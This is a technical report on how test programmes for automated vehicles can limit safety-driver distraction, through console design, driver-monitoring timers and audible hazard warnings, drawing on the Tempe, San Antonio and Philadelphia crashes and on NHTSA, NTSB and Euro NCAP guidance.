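NHTSA's guidelines for screens built into cars are a useful starting point. NHTSA recommends that drivers be able to complete a task with glances of two seconds or less, totaling no more than 12 seconds. In an alternative test, participants can see the device for only 1.5 seconds at a time and must finish within eight views, or 12 seconds in total. If a task fails, the carmaker should lock it out so the driver can't do it while driving.

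NHTSA wants carmakers to lock out some activities without testing them, including typing messages, watching video unrelated to driving and reading text that scrolls automatically. A live feed of log messages on an engineer's console would count as scrolling text.

The guidelines set limits on glances because research has linked time with eyes off the road to crash risk. NHTSA found no such established link for other measures, such as how well a driver keeps to the lane. Converting the glance limits into distance makes them easier to judge.

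| Speed | Distance covered in 2 s | Distance covered in 12 s | Distance needed to stop for a hazard that appears as a 2 s glance begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 m | 134 m | 40 m |
| 35 mph | 31 m | 188 m | 60 m |
| 44 mph | 39 m | 236 m | 79 m |

The last column assumes that the driver brakes 0.94 seconds after looking up, the average emergency braking time used in the previous section, and that the car decelerates at 0.92 g. At 44 mph the driver needs 79 m, slightly more than the 74 m between the car and the pedestrian when the road straightened in Tempe. Even a glance within the guidelines, if it had begun at that moment, would have left the driver too little distance to stop for her.

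The test is also more lenient than the two-second figure suggests. Under the criteria NHTSA clarified in the Federal Register (2014), at least 21 of 24 participants must have an average glance of two seconds or less. For at least 21 participants, no more than 15% of glances, rounded up to the next whole number, may also last longer than two seconds.

The rounding allows every participant at least one long glance. Someone who looked away four times, for 1, 1, 1 and 5 seconds, would pass with an average of two seconds and a total of eight. The driver in Tempe looked down for five seconds just before the crash. A simple tagging button is unlikely to produce such a glance, but a company that tests its console this way should check the longest glance as well as the average.

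NHTSA's voluntary *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* leave out much of what a test company needs. They exclude voice controls and any device added after the car leaves the factory, such as a tablet that a test company bolts to the dashboard. In 2016 NHTSA proposed a second set of guidelines for portable and aftermarket devices, which encouraged features such as a "Driver Mode" to limit the time a driver spends looking away from the road.

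The test also sets no limit on how often a driver may do a task on the road, because participants perform each task only once. NHTSA itself warns that a mild distraction can become as risky as a severe one if the driver engages in it often enough. Uber's one-touch tags would probably have passed the test easily, whether drivers made two an hour or 50.

How well a limit for ordinary drivers suits safety drivers is debatable. Looking away may often be less risky than in manual driving, because a car that steers itself will not usually drift out of its lane during a glance. But a safety driver is there to catch the ADS's mistakes and can't know in advance when they will come. NHTSA's benchmark for acceptable distraction is tuning a radio by hand. This may be reasonable for car owners, who will want to use the radio anyway, but a test company chooses which tasks to give its drivers. It seems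 best to treat two seconds as an outer limit for tasks the driver must do, not as permission to add tasks that fit within it.

Two of NHTSA's principles apply well to any console. Drivers should be able to interrupt a task at any time, and they should control its pace. Uber's prompt disappeared after 10 seconds, so drivers could not respond at their own pace.

### Removing the task or giving it to a colleague

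The simplest solution is to stop asking the driver for information. Experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues support this, since people became complacent only when they had other work to do. However, engineers then lose observations that no sensor records, such as when a manoeuvre was legal but alarming.

This approach fails if engineers still want the information and ask drivers for it informally. Drivers may then write notes or type them into a phone, which is worse than using a well-designed button. Managers have to make sure that both engineers and drivers know the task is no longer part of the driver's job.

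If someone must take notes during the drive, a second person can do it. Uber returned to this arrangement after the crash. The person in the driver's seat only had to monitor the road and take over in an emergency, while the person in the passenger seat tagged events and acted as a second monitor. Uber also trained the two to communicate during autonomous driving.

Having a colleague in the car take notes raises wage costs, since every hour of driving takes two people's time. The safety benefit is also smaller than it first appears, because a colleague typing on a laptop isn't watching the road, and each person may assume that the other has seen a hazard. A programme that wants the colleague to watch for hazards too has to keep the note-taking light enough for them to look up most of the time.

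A colleague can also distract the driver. NHTSA counts interacting with passengers as a distraction, and AVSC asks crews to talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle. Even a relevant question, such as "Why did you take over?", gives the driver the same mental work as Uber's icons did if a colleague asks it straight after the event. It would be better for the colleague to note the time and ask at the next stop.

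A bright laptop screen, or one with moving images, also attracts the driver's eyes, even when a colleague is using it. NHTSA's guidelines apply to built-in screens that the driver can easily see or reach, even if the carmaker intended them only for passengers. A test company can follow the same principle by angling the laptop away from the driver or by having the colleague sit in the back, although the view of the road is poorer from there.

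### Letting the car keep the record

Much of what engineers want is already in the vehicle's data. Investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the Tempe crash from the car's log, without any tag from the driver. The tablet's records covered everything it displayed and every touch. A test programme can have software flag each takeover, each instance of hard braking and each object whose classification keeps changing, then save the data from before and after each event.

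Automatic logging takes engineering time and storage, but none of the driver's attention. Its main weakness is that it flags only what someone has programmed it to look for. A rule about system faults would have missed the pedestrian in Tempe, whom a rule about changing classifications would have flagged. If an ADS consistently misclassifies an object and nothing happens as a result, the log may show no sign of the error. Adding more triggers helps, but engineers then have more false alarms to review and may start to skim them.

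A log can't record the driver's reasoning. A driver who brakes because of a child near the kerb and one who brakes out of general caution produce much the same log data. Cabin audio and video may show the reason in some cases, and the driver can explain the rest after the trip.

### Tagging by button or voice

When only the driver can spot an event, a single button is probably the least demanding way to mark it. The driver should be able to find the button by touch, ideally without taking a hand off the wheel. One press records the time, and engineers get everything else from the log.

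The system should also save the minute or so before the driver presses the button. The driver can then wait until the road is calm to press it, rather than tagging the event "as soon as possible", as Uber asked its drivers to do.

Pressing the tagging button doesn't record why the driver pressed it, and drivers will sometimes press it by accident. A more serious risk is that, if the button feels like one of the ADS buttons, a driver who means to make a note could switch off the automation without realising it. Uber's cars had one button to disengage the ADS and another to disable it, and drivers could also end automated driving with the steering wheel or either pedal. The tagging button needs a different shape and position from the ADS buttons, and switching off the ADS should always produce a distinct sound.

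Speech lets the driver add a reason while looking ahead. A study described in a US Department of Transportation press release found no direct increase in crash risk from talking on a mobile phone. But reaching for a phone, looking up a contact and dialling tripled the risk, and even hands-free calls involved looking at or handling a device at least half the time.

Voice tagging will still draw the driver's eyes from the road if the driver needs to wake a screen, choose from a menu or check a transcript. When speech recognition fails, people also tend to look at the screen to see what went wrong. A safer design records a few seconds of sound after a button press and transcribes it later. A short tone can confirm that the recording has started, as long as it sounds nothing like an alert.

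The phone study is only weak evidence that voice tagging is harmless. Unlike a phone conversation, describing an ADS error requires the driver to remember what happened and put it into words while new things are happening on the road. Drivers can also pause a conversation more easily than they can ignore a system waiting for an answer. A word or two, such as "late braking", is enough to remind the driver of the error afterwards, and the driver should be free to say nothing.

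### Waiting until the car has stopped

Drivers can give fuller explanations once they have parked. AVSC recommends that the crew report ADS problems, newly encountered events and unplanned interventions in a briefing after each trip, shift or mission. A separate team should review any unusual cases the crew flagged during the trip.

The main drawback of delaying diagnostic work is that drivers forget details. After a few hours, a driver may remember that the car braked for no reason but not which of four junctions it happened at. Replaying the video at each tagged moment should help considerably. Extra stops would keep memories fresher but use up testing time, and a driver under pressure to finish the route may not make them. Scheduled breaks are a poor time for this work because they are there so that the driver can rest.

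A company can enforce the delay by locking the console while someone is driving. Uber's tablet restricted tagging when the car was in motion, but NHTSA counts the driver of an automatic as still driving at a red light until the transmission is in "Park". On the Tempe trip, a lock that opened at every stop would have left the console unlocked for almost a fifth of the time.

NHTSA's definition is better for a test vehicle because an automated vehicle can pull away from traffic lights while its driver is still writing a note. In an ordinary car, the driver has to do something before the car moves, which encourages them to look up first.

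Locking the tablet can go wrong in other ways. If the lock also hides whether the ADS is engaged, the driver may lose track of who is driving, so that indicator should stay visible near the driver's line of sight. If the driver and a colleague share one tablet, a driver working alone can use the passenger's override. Locking the company's tablet also has no effect on a personal phone, which is what distracted the driver in the Tempe crash.

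### What AVSC and SAE recommend

AVSC's view that safety is the driver's only job leaves little room for tagging, but its explicit device ban covers only personal electronics, which drivers may not use while the vehicle is moving. A colleague may not use personal devices while the ADS is driving, but may operate the equipment needed to monitor and run the ADS. AVSC does not expressly forbid the driver from using a company tablet, so a test programme should write that rule itself.

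For early-stage testing, AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle, with a clear division of labour. Each should be free to raise any concern. AVSC defines the early stage as the demonstration of a prototype in its operating environment, and each company has to judge when it has moved past this stage.

According to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the 2019 revision of SAE International's road-testing standard, J3018, recommended two people so that one could focus on the road while the other entered data. The revision also reasoned that two people can keep each other attentive.

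The two reasons for having a second person point to different times for removing that person. Note-taking may become lighter as software improves and fewer events need explaining, which makes a one-person crew look sufficient. But complacency is a greater risk with a mature prototype, so a programme that removes the second person at that stage could be doing so when the driver most needs company.

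The next edition, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), incorporated material from AVSC's guidance. Unlike AVSC's document, it also covers Level 3 prototypes. SAE asks for accurate and consistent reports of unexpected behaviour so that engineers can find the cause later. A crew can provide these through automatic logs and a briefing after the trip, so the driver doesn't have to type anything.

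SAE also allows changes to the ADS software during a test only after a qualified person, such as a development engineer, has judged that they pose no unacceptable risk. In a two-person crew, a colleague with a laptop may be able to change how the car behaves as well as take notes. The driver should hear about any such change before it takes effect, since the car may no longer behave as they expect.

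*SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), a commentary on the standard, calls it an excellent starting point but says it pays too little attention to measuring whether safety drivers reduce risk. Console changes need measuring too. A company that moves tagging from a tablet to a button can compare how often and how long its drivers look at the centre stack before and after the change. It should also check how many events they still report, because drivers may be looking at the console less only because they are using it less.

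## Detecting inattention and timing the reminder

Even without tags and menus to handle, a driver can be distracted by a personal phone, the view from the side window or their own thoughts. A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is paying attention and triggers a reminder if not. Software can't measure attention directly, so designers usually have it track where the driver's eyes point or whether their hands hold the wheel, and they set how many seconds a lapse can last before the reminder. That limit and the rule for restarting the count can determine whether the reminder comes early enough to matter.

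### What a gaze camera measures

The NTSB's 2026 report on the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia describes in unusual detail how one production system, Ford's BlueCruise partial automation, monitors the driver. In each crash, the car that struck another vehicle was a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A camera on top of the steering column faces the driver, and software estimates the direction of the driver's head and eyes. The software then assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the infotainment screen or a footwell, and counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive.

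These zones are coarse. The gaze estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 6.6 cm at the lower edge of the windscreen. At 50 m down the road, the same error is about 3.6 m, roughly the width of a traffic lane. A camera with this much error can show that a driver is facing the road, but not whether they are looking at a pedestrian or at the empty lane next to the pedestrian.

Drivers look away in two main ways, which testers call owl movements, where the whole head turns, and lizard movements, where mostly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will miss a lizard movement such as a glance down at a phone. The Sydney study of safety drivers described earlier had this weakness. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates new cars partly by its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which scores the two movements separately.

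Clothing and posture can also block the camera. Euro NCAP expects a monitor to work in bright sun and near darkness, and with face masks, beards and lightly tinted glasses. Very dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe or a hand on top of the steering wheel may stop it from working, but the car must then tell the driver within 10 seconds. A test company can be stricter than a carmaker by banning hats and dark glasses on shift and treating a blocked camera as a reason to stop automated driving.

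Even with a clear view of the driver, a driver monitor can only estimate attention. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's monitor estimated the driver's attention incorrectly. Ford designed the system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

### What steering torque measures

Many partial automation systems have relied on a sensor that measures torque on the steering wheel. BlueCruise uses one alongside the camera in its hands-required mode. If the sensor detects no steering input for 15 seconds, a visual alert appears, followed by more insistent alerts. A car at 44 mph travels almost 300 m in those 15 seconds.

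Steering torque indicates little beyond whether a hand is on the wheel. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko (2018) studied owners who used Tesla's Autopilot daily, mostly on highways. Whether their eyes were on the road was unrelated to whether their hands were on the wheel. Some mostly held the wheel and others mostly didn't, so a torque sensor would have measured their habits more than their attention.

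The San Antonio driver received two alerts to put his hands on the wheel, and both times the car registered his steering within two seconds. He crashed more than five minutes later, while looking mostly at a screen.

Torque sensing suits safety drivers even less. Uber told its drivers to hold their hands just above the wheel, so a torque sensor would not have detected a driver who followed instructions. A driver who applied torque might have switched off the automation, since turning the wheel was one way to take over. The NTSB has pressed carmakers since 2017 to find a better way to monitor drivers than torque alone. A camera is the better choice for a test vehicle too, despite its faults.

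### How BlueCruise escalates

BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted after 5 seconds of looking away from the road without a break. Its alerts then build up in stages:

1. **At 5 seconds**, a driver looking at the instrument cluster gets a visual alert there. A driver looking anywhere else gets the visual alert and a chime together.
2. **At 8 seconds**, the chime joins the visual alert for a driver who has kept looking at the cluster.
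3. **If the driver still doesn't look up**, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a haptic alert, one the driver can feel.
4. **As a last resort**, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

Starting with light alone makes some sense when the driver is already looking at the cluster, since the message appears in front of them. But if they don't take it in, another three seconds pass before the chime. At 75 mph, the car travels 167 m before the light comes on and 267 m before the chime sounds.

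A more serious weakness is at the start of the sequence, where any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally resets the 5-second timer. Such a brief look is easy to make but hardly long enough for a driver to take in a motorway scene at night.

### Why the San Antonio driver got no final alert

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 struck a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before impact. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station, and the driver monitor recorded him looking back and forth between the road and the infotainment screen.

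The table applies two timers, both starting from zero, to his last 5 seconds. The continuous timer resets whenever he looks at the road, as Ford's did. The accumulating timer adds up the time he spends looking away and resets only after he has watched the road for 2 seconds straight.

| Time before impact | Looking at | Length | Continuous timer at end | Accumulating timer at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
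| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Console | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Console | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Console | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver looked at the console for 4 of the 5 seconds, but the continuous timer never exceeded 1.6 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. Shortening Ford's limit from 5 seconds to 2 would not have triggered one, because each look lasted less than 2 seconds, which is also NHTSA's limit for a single glance.

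An accumulating timer set to 2 seconds would have sounded 2.6 seconds before impact, probably too late for the driver to stop. If the car could brake as hard as the one in Tempe, it needed to start braking about 1.9 seconds before impact. That would have left a distracted driver 0.7 seconds to look up, find an unexpected car in the dark and reach the pedal. By a rough estimate, looking up and braking takes 2.05 seconds, so the reminder needed to sound nearly 4 seconds before impact. The driver might still have steered around the Honda, as the driver ahead of him had just done.

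The car's earlier alerts are more useful evidence. It gave him two, each with light and sound, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds each time. Adding these periods to the final 4 seconds, the NTSB estimated that he had his eyes off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The estimate is a little loose, since most of the look away that triggered the first alert happened more than 30 seconds before the crash. Counting only time within the last 30 seconds, the records establish about 10 seconds of looking away, though the true figure may well be higher.

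By 5 seconds before impact he was looking at the console again, at most 3 seconds after the second alert. No further alert sounded, so the reminder had evidently made him look up for long enough to clear it, but only briefly. A system that kept sounding until he had watched the road for 2 seconds would at least have required a proper look. He might still have missed the Honda, because the car ahead may have been hiding it. Its driver estimated that she changed lanes between 5 and 15 seconds before the collision.

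### Would a reminder have helped in Tempe?

The chime that Uber added after the crash could sound as soon as a driver looked at a phone for too long, without a supervisor having to check the cabin video. Its effect on Uber's safety record is impossible to isolate because Uber made several other safety changes at the same time.

Whether a chime would have helped that night depends on how long its timer ran before it sounded. The driver's last look down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The table shows the time left to start braking and still stop short of the pedestrian, using the same formula and braking force as before.

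| Continuous timer | Reminder sounds before impact | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 s | 2.9 s |
| 3 s | 3 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 s | 2 s | 0.9 s |
| 5 s | 1 s | None |

The 5-second timer Ford chose would have sounded just as she looked up by herself. A 2-second timer would have given an average distracted driver enough time, with most of a second to spare. On this estimate, a 3-second timer would have sounded slightly too late, and the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 16 mph.

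These results are a little optimistic, because a reminder doesn't tell the driver where to look. The estimate of 2.05 seconds allows 0.94 seconds for braking once the driver looks up. Drivers in the simulator took 1.46 seconds to respond to a crossing pedestrian, and using that figure instead raises the total to about 2.6 seconds. The 2-second timer still passes, but the simulated crossing took place in daylight.

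Whether a reminder comes in time also depends on when the driver happens to look away. If she had looked down when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, a reminder would have had to sound within about 0.8 seconds for her to stop in time. A timer that short would be unusable because checking a mirror can take as long. Reminders make long looks away shorter and rarer, but they can't protect a driver who looks away briefly just when they need to react.

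An accumulating timer in Tempe would have counted much more than those last 6 seconds. The driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, or about 10 seconds in every 30 on average. Even a 3-second continuous timer would have sounded several times in the final three minutes. If those reminders had also reached a supervisor, someone could have ended the drive before the car returned to Mill Avenue.

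### What the NTSB and Euro NCAP ask for

In letters sent in April, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The systems should at least:

- warn about short glances away that add up over a prolonged period;
- distinguish real looks at the road from attention to an object, such as a phone, in the driver's line of sight;
- use more than one kind of signal from the first alert onwards, at intervals that keep the eyes off the road as little as possible.

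It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. BlueCruise as fitted to the San Antonio car would not meet the first request, and its light-only initial alert would not meet the third. The recommendations are not binding, and they don't specify the numbers a designer most needs, such as how many total seconds of inattention should trigger a reminder and over what period.

Euro NCAP does give numbers. The July 2026 edition of its rules compares with Ford's design as follows.

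| | BlueCruise in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Warning after 3 to 4 s |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 s within 30 s, or another accepted method |
| What ends the count | 0.2 s looking at the road | A look long enough to take in the road situation fully |
| First warning | Light, with or without sound | Light with sound, vibration or both |

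Carmakers earn rating points for meeting these rules, but they can sell cars that don't meet them. The NTSB, summarising the October 2025 edition, said the count resets after 2 seconds of looking at the road, but Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has the carmaker declare its own reset time. The test driver keeps each look at the road shorter than that, and the warning must arrive within 2 seconds of the total the carmaker has declared. Euro NCAP reviews the carmaker's evidence first, but a test company copying the rules should write down its own reset time, for which 2 seconds is a sensible start.

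The 10-second rule might not have caught the San Antonio driver any sooner. If he never looked at the road long enough between his two alerts to restart the count, his total reached 10 seconds about 8 seconds before impact, when BlueCruise was already alerting him. If he did, a new count starting with his second long look away could have reached only 9 seconds by the time he crashed. The 3-to-4-second limit on single looks away would have helped more reliably, by bringing both of his earlier alerts forward by at least a second.

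Euro NCAP gives carmakers no points for warning drivers about looks at mirrors and instruments, which it treats differently from looks at a phone or a passenger. A carmaker can instead earn points by making forward collision warning and emergency braking act earlier while the driver is looking away. The change must take effect within 1 second of the driver's eyes leaving the road. This is attractive for test vehicles because a driver checking a mirror hears nothing unless there is also a hazard. It works only if the collision warning detects the hazard, which is another reason to keep that system separate from the ADS.

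If the car also intervenes in these ways, Euro NCAP lets a driver who acknowledges the first distraction warning silence later ones until the next journey. This concession may keep car owners from looking for a way to switch off the whole system, but it would be a mistake in a test vehicle. A safety driver is at work and shouldn't be able to dismiss the reminders for the rest of a shift.

### How often a reminder would sound

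A 2-second timer is hard to work with all day, although the case for it looks strong. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the best available figures, from three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. All were Volvo employees, but none worked as test drivers or on developing automation. Each spent 30 minutes in a Volvo that followed another car at up to about 43 mph, steering and controlling its speed almost perfectly.

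In the first experiment, 30 people supervised the car without reminders. More than a third of them looked away for over 8 seconds at least once, and one fell asleep. In the second, 16 people received a visual message if they looked away for 3.4 seconds, or for most of a 12-second period. If they ignored it, the message turned red and the car slowed gently. A researcher in the back seat watched each driver's face on video and triggered the messages, so the experiment tested reminders without the errors of a real gaze tracker.

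Nobody in the second group looked away for more than 8 seconds. The typical share of glances longer than 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%, and the share longer than 4 seconds fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The second group also had more detailed instructions, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the reminders.

Multiplying these shares by the number of glances per hour gives an estimate of how often a continuous timer would sound, but only a rough one, because it combines medians with averages.

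| Timer | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | About 64 an hour | About 46 an hour |
| 4 s | About 7 an hour | About 3 an hour |

Even among drivers who were receiving reminders, a 2-second timer would have sounded about once every 80 seconds. Trained safety drivers on a busy street probably look away less than office staff on an empty test track, but they could still start to ignore the chime over a long shift.

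One way to reduce the number of reminders is to vary the limit with speed. In the Tempe example, a 3-second timer left slightly too little time at 44 mph. At 35 mph, with the same 3 seconds to impact, a driver would have about 2.1 seconds to start braking, which is just enough on the same estimate. A programme could therefore use 3 seconds on slower streets and 2 seconds on faster roads, with an accumulating timer running at all speeds. The limit shouldn't go much beyond 3 seconds even at low speeds, because slow streets have their own dangers, especially pedestrians who step out close to the car.

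The NTSB similarly observed that BlueCruise did not lower its alert thresholds in the Philadelphia work zone. A test company usually knows its routes, so it can set stricter limits near schools, roadworks or junctions where the ADS has performed poorly.

### Looking at the road and still crashing

Each drive in the Volvo experiments ended with the car in front unexpectedly swerving aside to reveal a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about 3 seconds before the test car would reach it. The Volvo braked by itself in the first experiment, but in the other two it did nothing and the driver had to act.

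Of the 76 drivers in those two experiments, 21 (28%) hit the object. Victor and colleagues report that these drivers, who had received reminders, were looking at the object when they crashed. Drivers in the third experiment had also been told during half an hour of training that the car would not detect some obstacles. Sixteen of these 60 drivers crashed, compared with 5 of 16 in the second experiment, a difference too small to attribute to the training.

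Reminders to hold the wheel made no clear difference either. Nine of the 30 drivers who received them crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who received only reminders to watch the road. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, likewise found that drivers responded no sooner with their hands on the wheel. Her thesis came from the same Volvo research programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

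Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust rating was 6.2, compared with 3.8 among drivers who avoided the obstacle. People often revise such ratings in hindsight, but drivers who have just crashed have good reason to lower theirs.

Looking at the road made drivers more likely to avoid a crash but didn't guarantee it. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash.

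The setting may have exaggerated the problem. There was no other traffic, researchers sat in the car, and some participants said afterwards that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. But a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar problem. Drivers first manoeuvred to avoid the hazard significantly later with partial automation than when driving by hand, although automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at it.

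Safety drivers have one clear advantage over the Volvo employees, because their job is to expect mistakes, but that advantage may not last. Half an hour of smooth driving was enough to override explicit instructions for more than a quarter of the participants, and a safety driver may see weeks of smooth driving on the same route. Seeing the car fail once did not solve the problem either. In the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive, and almost a third of the drivers still hit the garbage bag 15 minutes later.

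A signal that tells drivers to act may avoid this problem. In another of Pipkorn's experiments, the car issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view, and all the drivers took over without a collision. Those drivers had been free to stop supervising, and the need for a takeover was known in advance. A prototype often can't give advance notice. A separate hazard warning is the nearest substitute, since it suggests that the ADS may not be handling a hazard, while an attention reminder leaves the driver to work out whether that is the case.

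### When reminders stop working

Drivers also learn how reminders work. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, reports that after the first week, drivers of partially automated cars responded sooner to the initial reminders, making them about half a second shorter on average. But in the 10 seconds before and after each alert, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel.

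IIHS found the effect on safety hard to measure, since a quicker response also ends each lapse sooner. The pattern still suggests that some drivers had learned to look away until the reminder came, much as train drivers learned to answer their vigilance signals from habit. A safety driver who uses the same system every working day has far more opportunity to develop this habit. Counting reminders over a whole shift makes the habit less rewarding. One reminder may mean nothing, but a supervisor should talk with a driver who triggers 10 in an hour and answers each within half a second.

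Euro NCAP separates sleepiness from distraction because a distracted driver can recover at once, while a drowsy one needs time away from driving. It counts eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and for 3 seconds or more as sleep. An alarm may wake a safety driver who has nodded off, but they will still be too tired to supervise a prototype. A single confirmed microsleep should end that driver's turn at the wheel, even if they feel fine afterwards.

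The last stage deals with a driver who doesn't respond at all. Euro NCAP allows a car to treat its driver as unresponsive if their eyes haven't returned to the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or have been closed for 6 seconds. BlueCruise eventually slows the car almost to a standstill in its lane. This is better than driving on with an unresponsive driver, but it leaves a nearly stationary car in fast traffic. Both of the Ford crashes began with a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane. Euro NCAP's version of this function can also move the car to a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency area.

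A Level 4 prototype should be able to pull over in the same way, but the ADS would be doing so without the driver supervising it. A second person in the car can watch the road during the manoeuvre, and can often wake or prompt the driver before the car needs to pull over.

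## Designing the audible hazard warning

An attention reminder can get a driver to look up, but a driver who is looking at a hazard may still assume that the car will deal with it. A hazard warning suggests that the car may not respond to the hazard. Sound suits this warning because drivers can hear it wherever they are looking, whereas a warning on a screen works only if they can see it.

People can miss a warning light even when they are waiting for one. Before their test-track experiment, Forkenbrock and colleagues had eight people sit in a parked car, watch a small monitor at the base of the windscreen and brake as soon as they noticed an alert. The participants missed 8 of the 96 light-only alerts, but none that included a sound. On average, they braked about 0.8 seconds after a sound alone and 1.1 seconds after a light alone.

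### Loud enough to hear

*Human Factors Design Guidance for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2016) recommends a warning at least 15 decibels (dB) louder than the cabin noise, but no louder than 90 dBA. The "A" means the measurement is weighted to reflect human hearing. An extra 10 dB sounds roughly twice as loud. The guidance also recommends that the warning be no more than 30 dB above the masked threshold, the quietest level at which someone can hear the sound over the background noise. Anything louder may startle or annoy the driver.

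Road tests suggest that a well-chosen sound can be a little quieter than the 15 dB rule implies. In *Driver-Vehicle Interfaces for Advanced Crash Warning Systems*, Lerner, Singer and colleagues (2015) had 34 people drive at about 60 mph and press a button whenever they heard one of 15 sounds or spoken messages. With the windows closed and no music, cabin noise averaged about 65 dBA and drivers rarely missed anything. With the front windows open, only about 10% heard three of the sounds played at 65 dBA, but most still heard all four played at 75 dBA.

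Under the 15 dB rule, a warning on that road would have to be 80 dBA. A later road test by Lewis, Eisert and colleagues (2017), in *Urgency Coding Validations*, played sounds at about 70 dBA. More than 95% of drivers heard each sound in a quiet cabin, but fewer than half heard three of the shorter ones over music.

A warning level of 75 dBA is a reasonable starting point for a test vehicle. Engineers should measure the noise at the driver's head with the test computers and their cooling fans running, then make the warning louder if necessary. A test company can also insist on closed windows and no music, which a carmaker can't.

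None of the drivers in the 2015 road test reported hearing loss. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) covers drivers who may need more than a sound. A company should play the warning to each safety driver at road speed during training and, if the driver doesn't reliably hear it, add a signal the driver can feel.

### Making it sound urgent

Lerner and colleagues also studied what makes people recognise a sound as a warning without having learned it. Participants sorted sounds into alarms, messages about the car's status and social notifications such as an incoming email. Four properties predicted their choices well, and people classified sounds with all four as alarms about 90% of the time. Only one sound in the first experiment had all four, but later experiments with more sounds, including one in a driving simulator, gave similar results. Lewis and colleagues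 then added a fifth property, short pulses.

| Property | Recommended value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base pitch | 1,000 to 2,500 Hz | Lewis and colleagues |
| Harmonics (multiples of the base pitch, which make a sound harsher) | At least 3, counting the base | Lerner and colleagues |
| Gap between bursts of sound | More than 15 ms, up to 125 ms | Lerner and colleagues |
| Share of each pulse at full volume | At least 70% | Lerner and colleagues |
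| Length of each pulse | Up to 200 ms | Lewis and colleagues |
| Pulse rate for an urgent sound | About 6 per second | Campbell and colleagues |

The 2016 guidance gives the gap as *at least* 125 ms, the reverse of the finding it cites. A longer gap makes a sound seem less urgent.

A sound that fits the table could have 100 ms pulses at 1,000 Hz with 65 ms gaps, or about six pulses a second. If each pulse takes 10 ms to fade in and 10 ms to fade out, it is at full volume for 80% of its length. Campbell and colleagues also want two strong components between 500 and 1,500 Hz, so that at least one is likely to be audible over the noise. The harmonics of a 1,000 Hz tone start at 2,000 Hz, so the designer would need to add another tone at, say, 1,400 Hz. This design is only a starting point for testing.

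Pitch seems to matter most. In a desktop simulator, Lewis and colleagues found that the sound with all five properties led to the fewest collisions and that sounds pitched at 700 or 3,000 Hz led to the most.

### Urgent without being unbearable

People generally react faster to a more urgent sound. But if the sound seems more urgent than the situation warrants, they may be confused or startled, or respond too forcefully. A driver who brakes hard at a false alarm creates the same danger as an ADS that brakes unnecessarily.

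In a laboratory study for NHTSA, sounds rated as more urgent also tended to be rated as more noticeable and more annoying. Some research cited by Campbell and colleagues suggests that shorter gaps and more repetitions add more urgency than annoyance, while other studies found that extra volume mainly adds annoyance. It therefore seems better to convey urgency through a warning's rhythm and make it only loud enough for drivers to hear.

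A spoken warning can be too urgent. In a simulator experiment, drivers crashed least often when they heard "Caution" loudly or "Danger" quietly, and most often when they heard "Danger" loudly.

### Tone, speech or a car horn

An abstract tone is quick, but people have to learn what it means. Speech is easier to understand but takes time to finish, and most of the research that Campbell and colleagues reviewed found that people responded to it more slowly. If a designer does use speech to warn of an imminent crash, Campbell and colleagues recommend a single word, spoken at about 200 words a minute, with no tone before it. Lerner and colleagues found that noise made spoken messages harder to understand.

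Drivers do not have to learn what a recognisable noise such as a car horn or skidding tyres means, and in some simulator studies they reacted faster to such noises than to tones or speech. However, in one study they were also more likely to respond to a false alarm when it used this kind of noise. That is a serious drawback in a prototype, which may give many false alarms.

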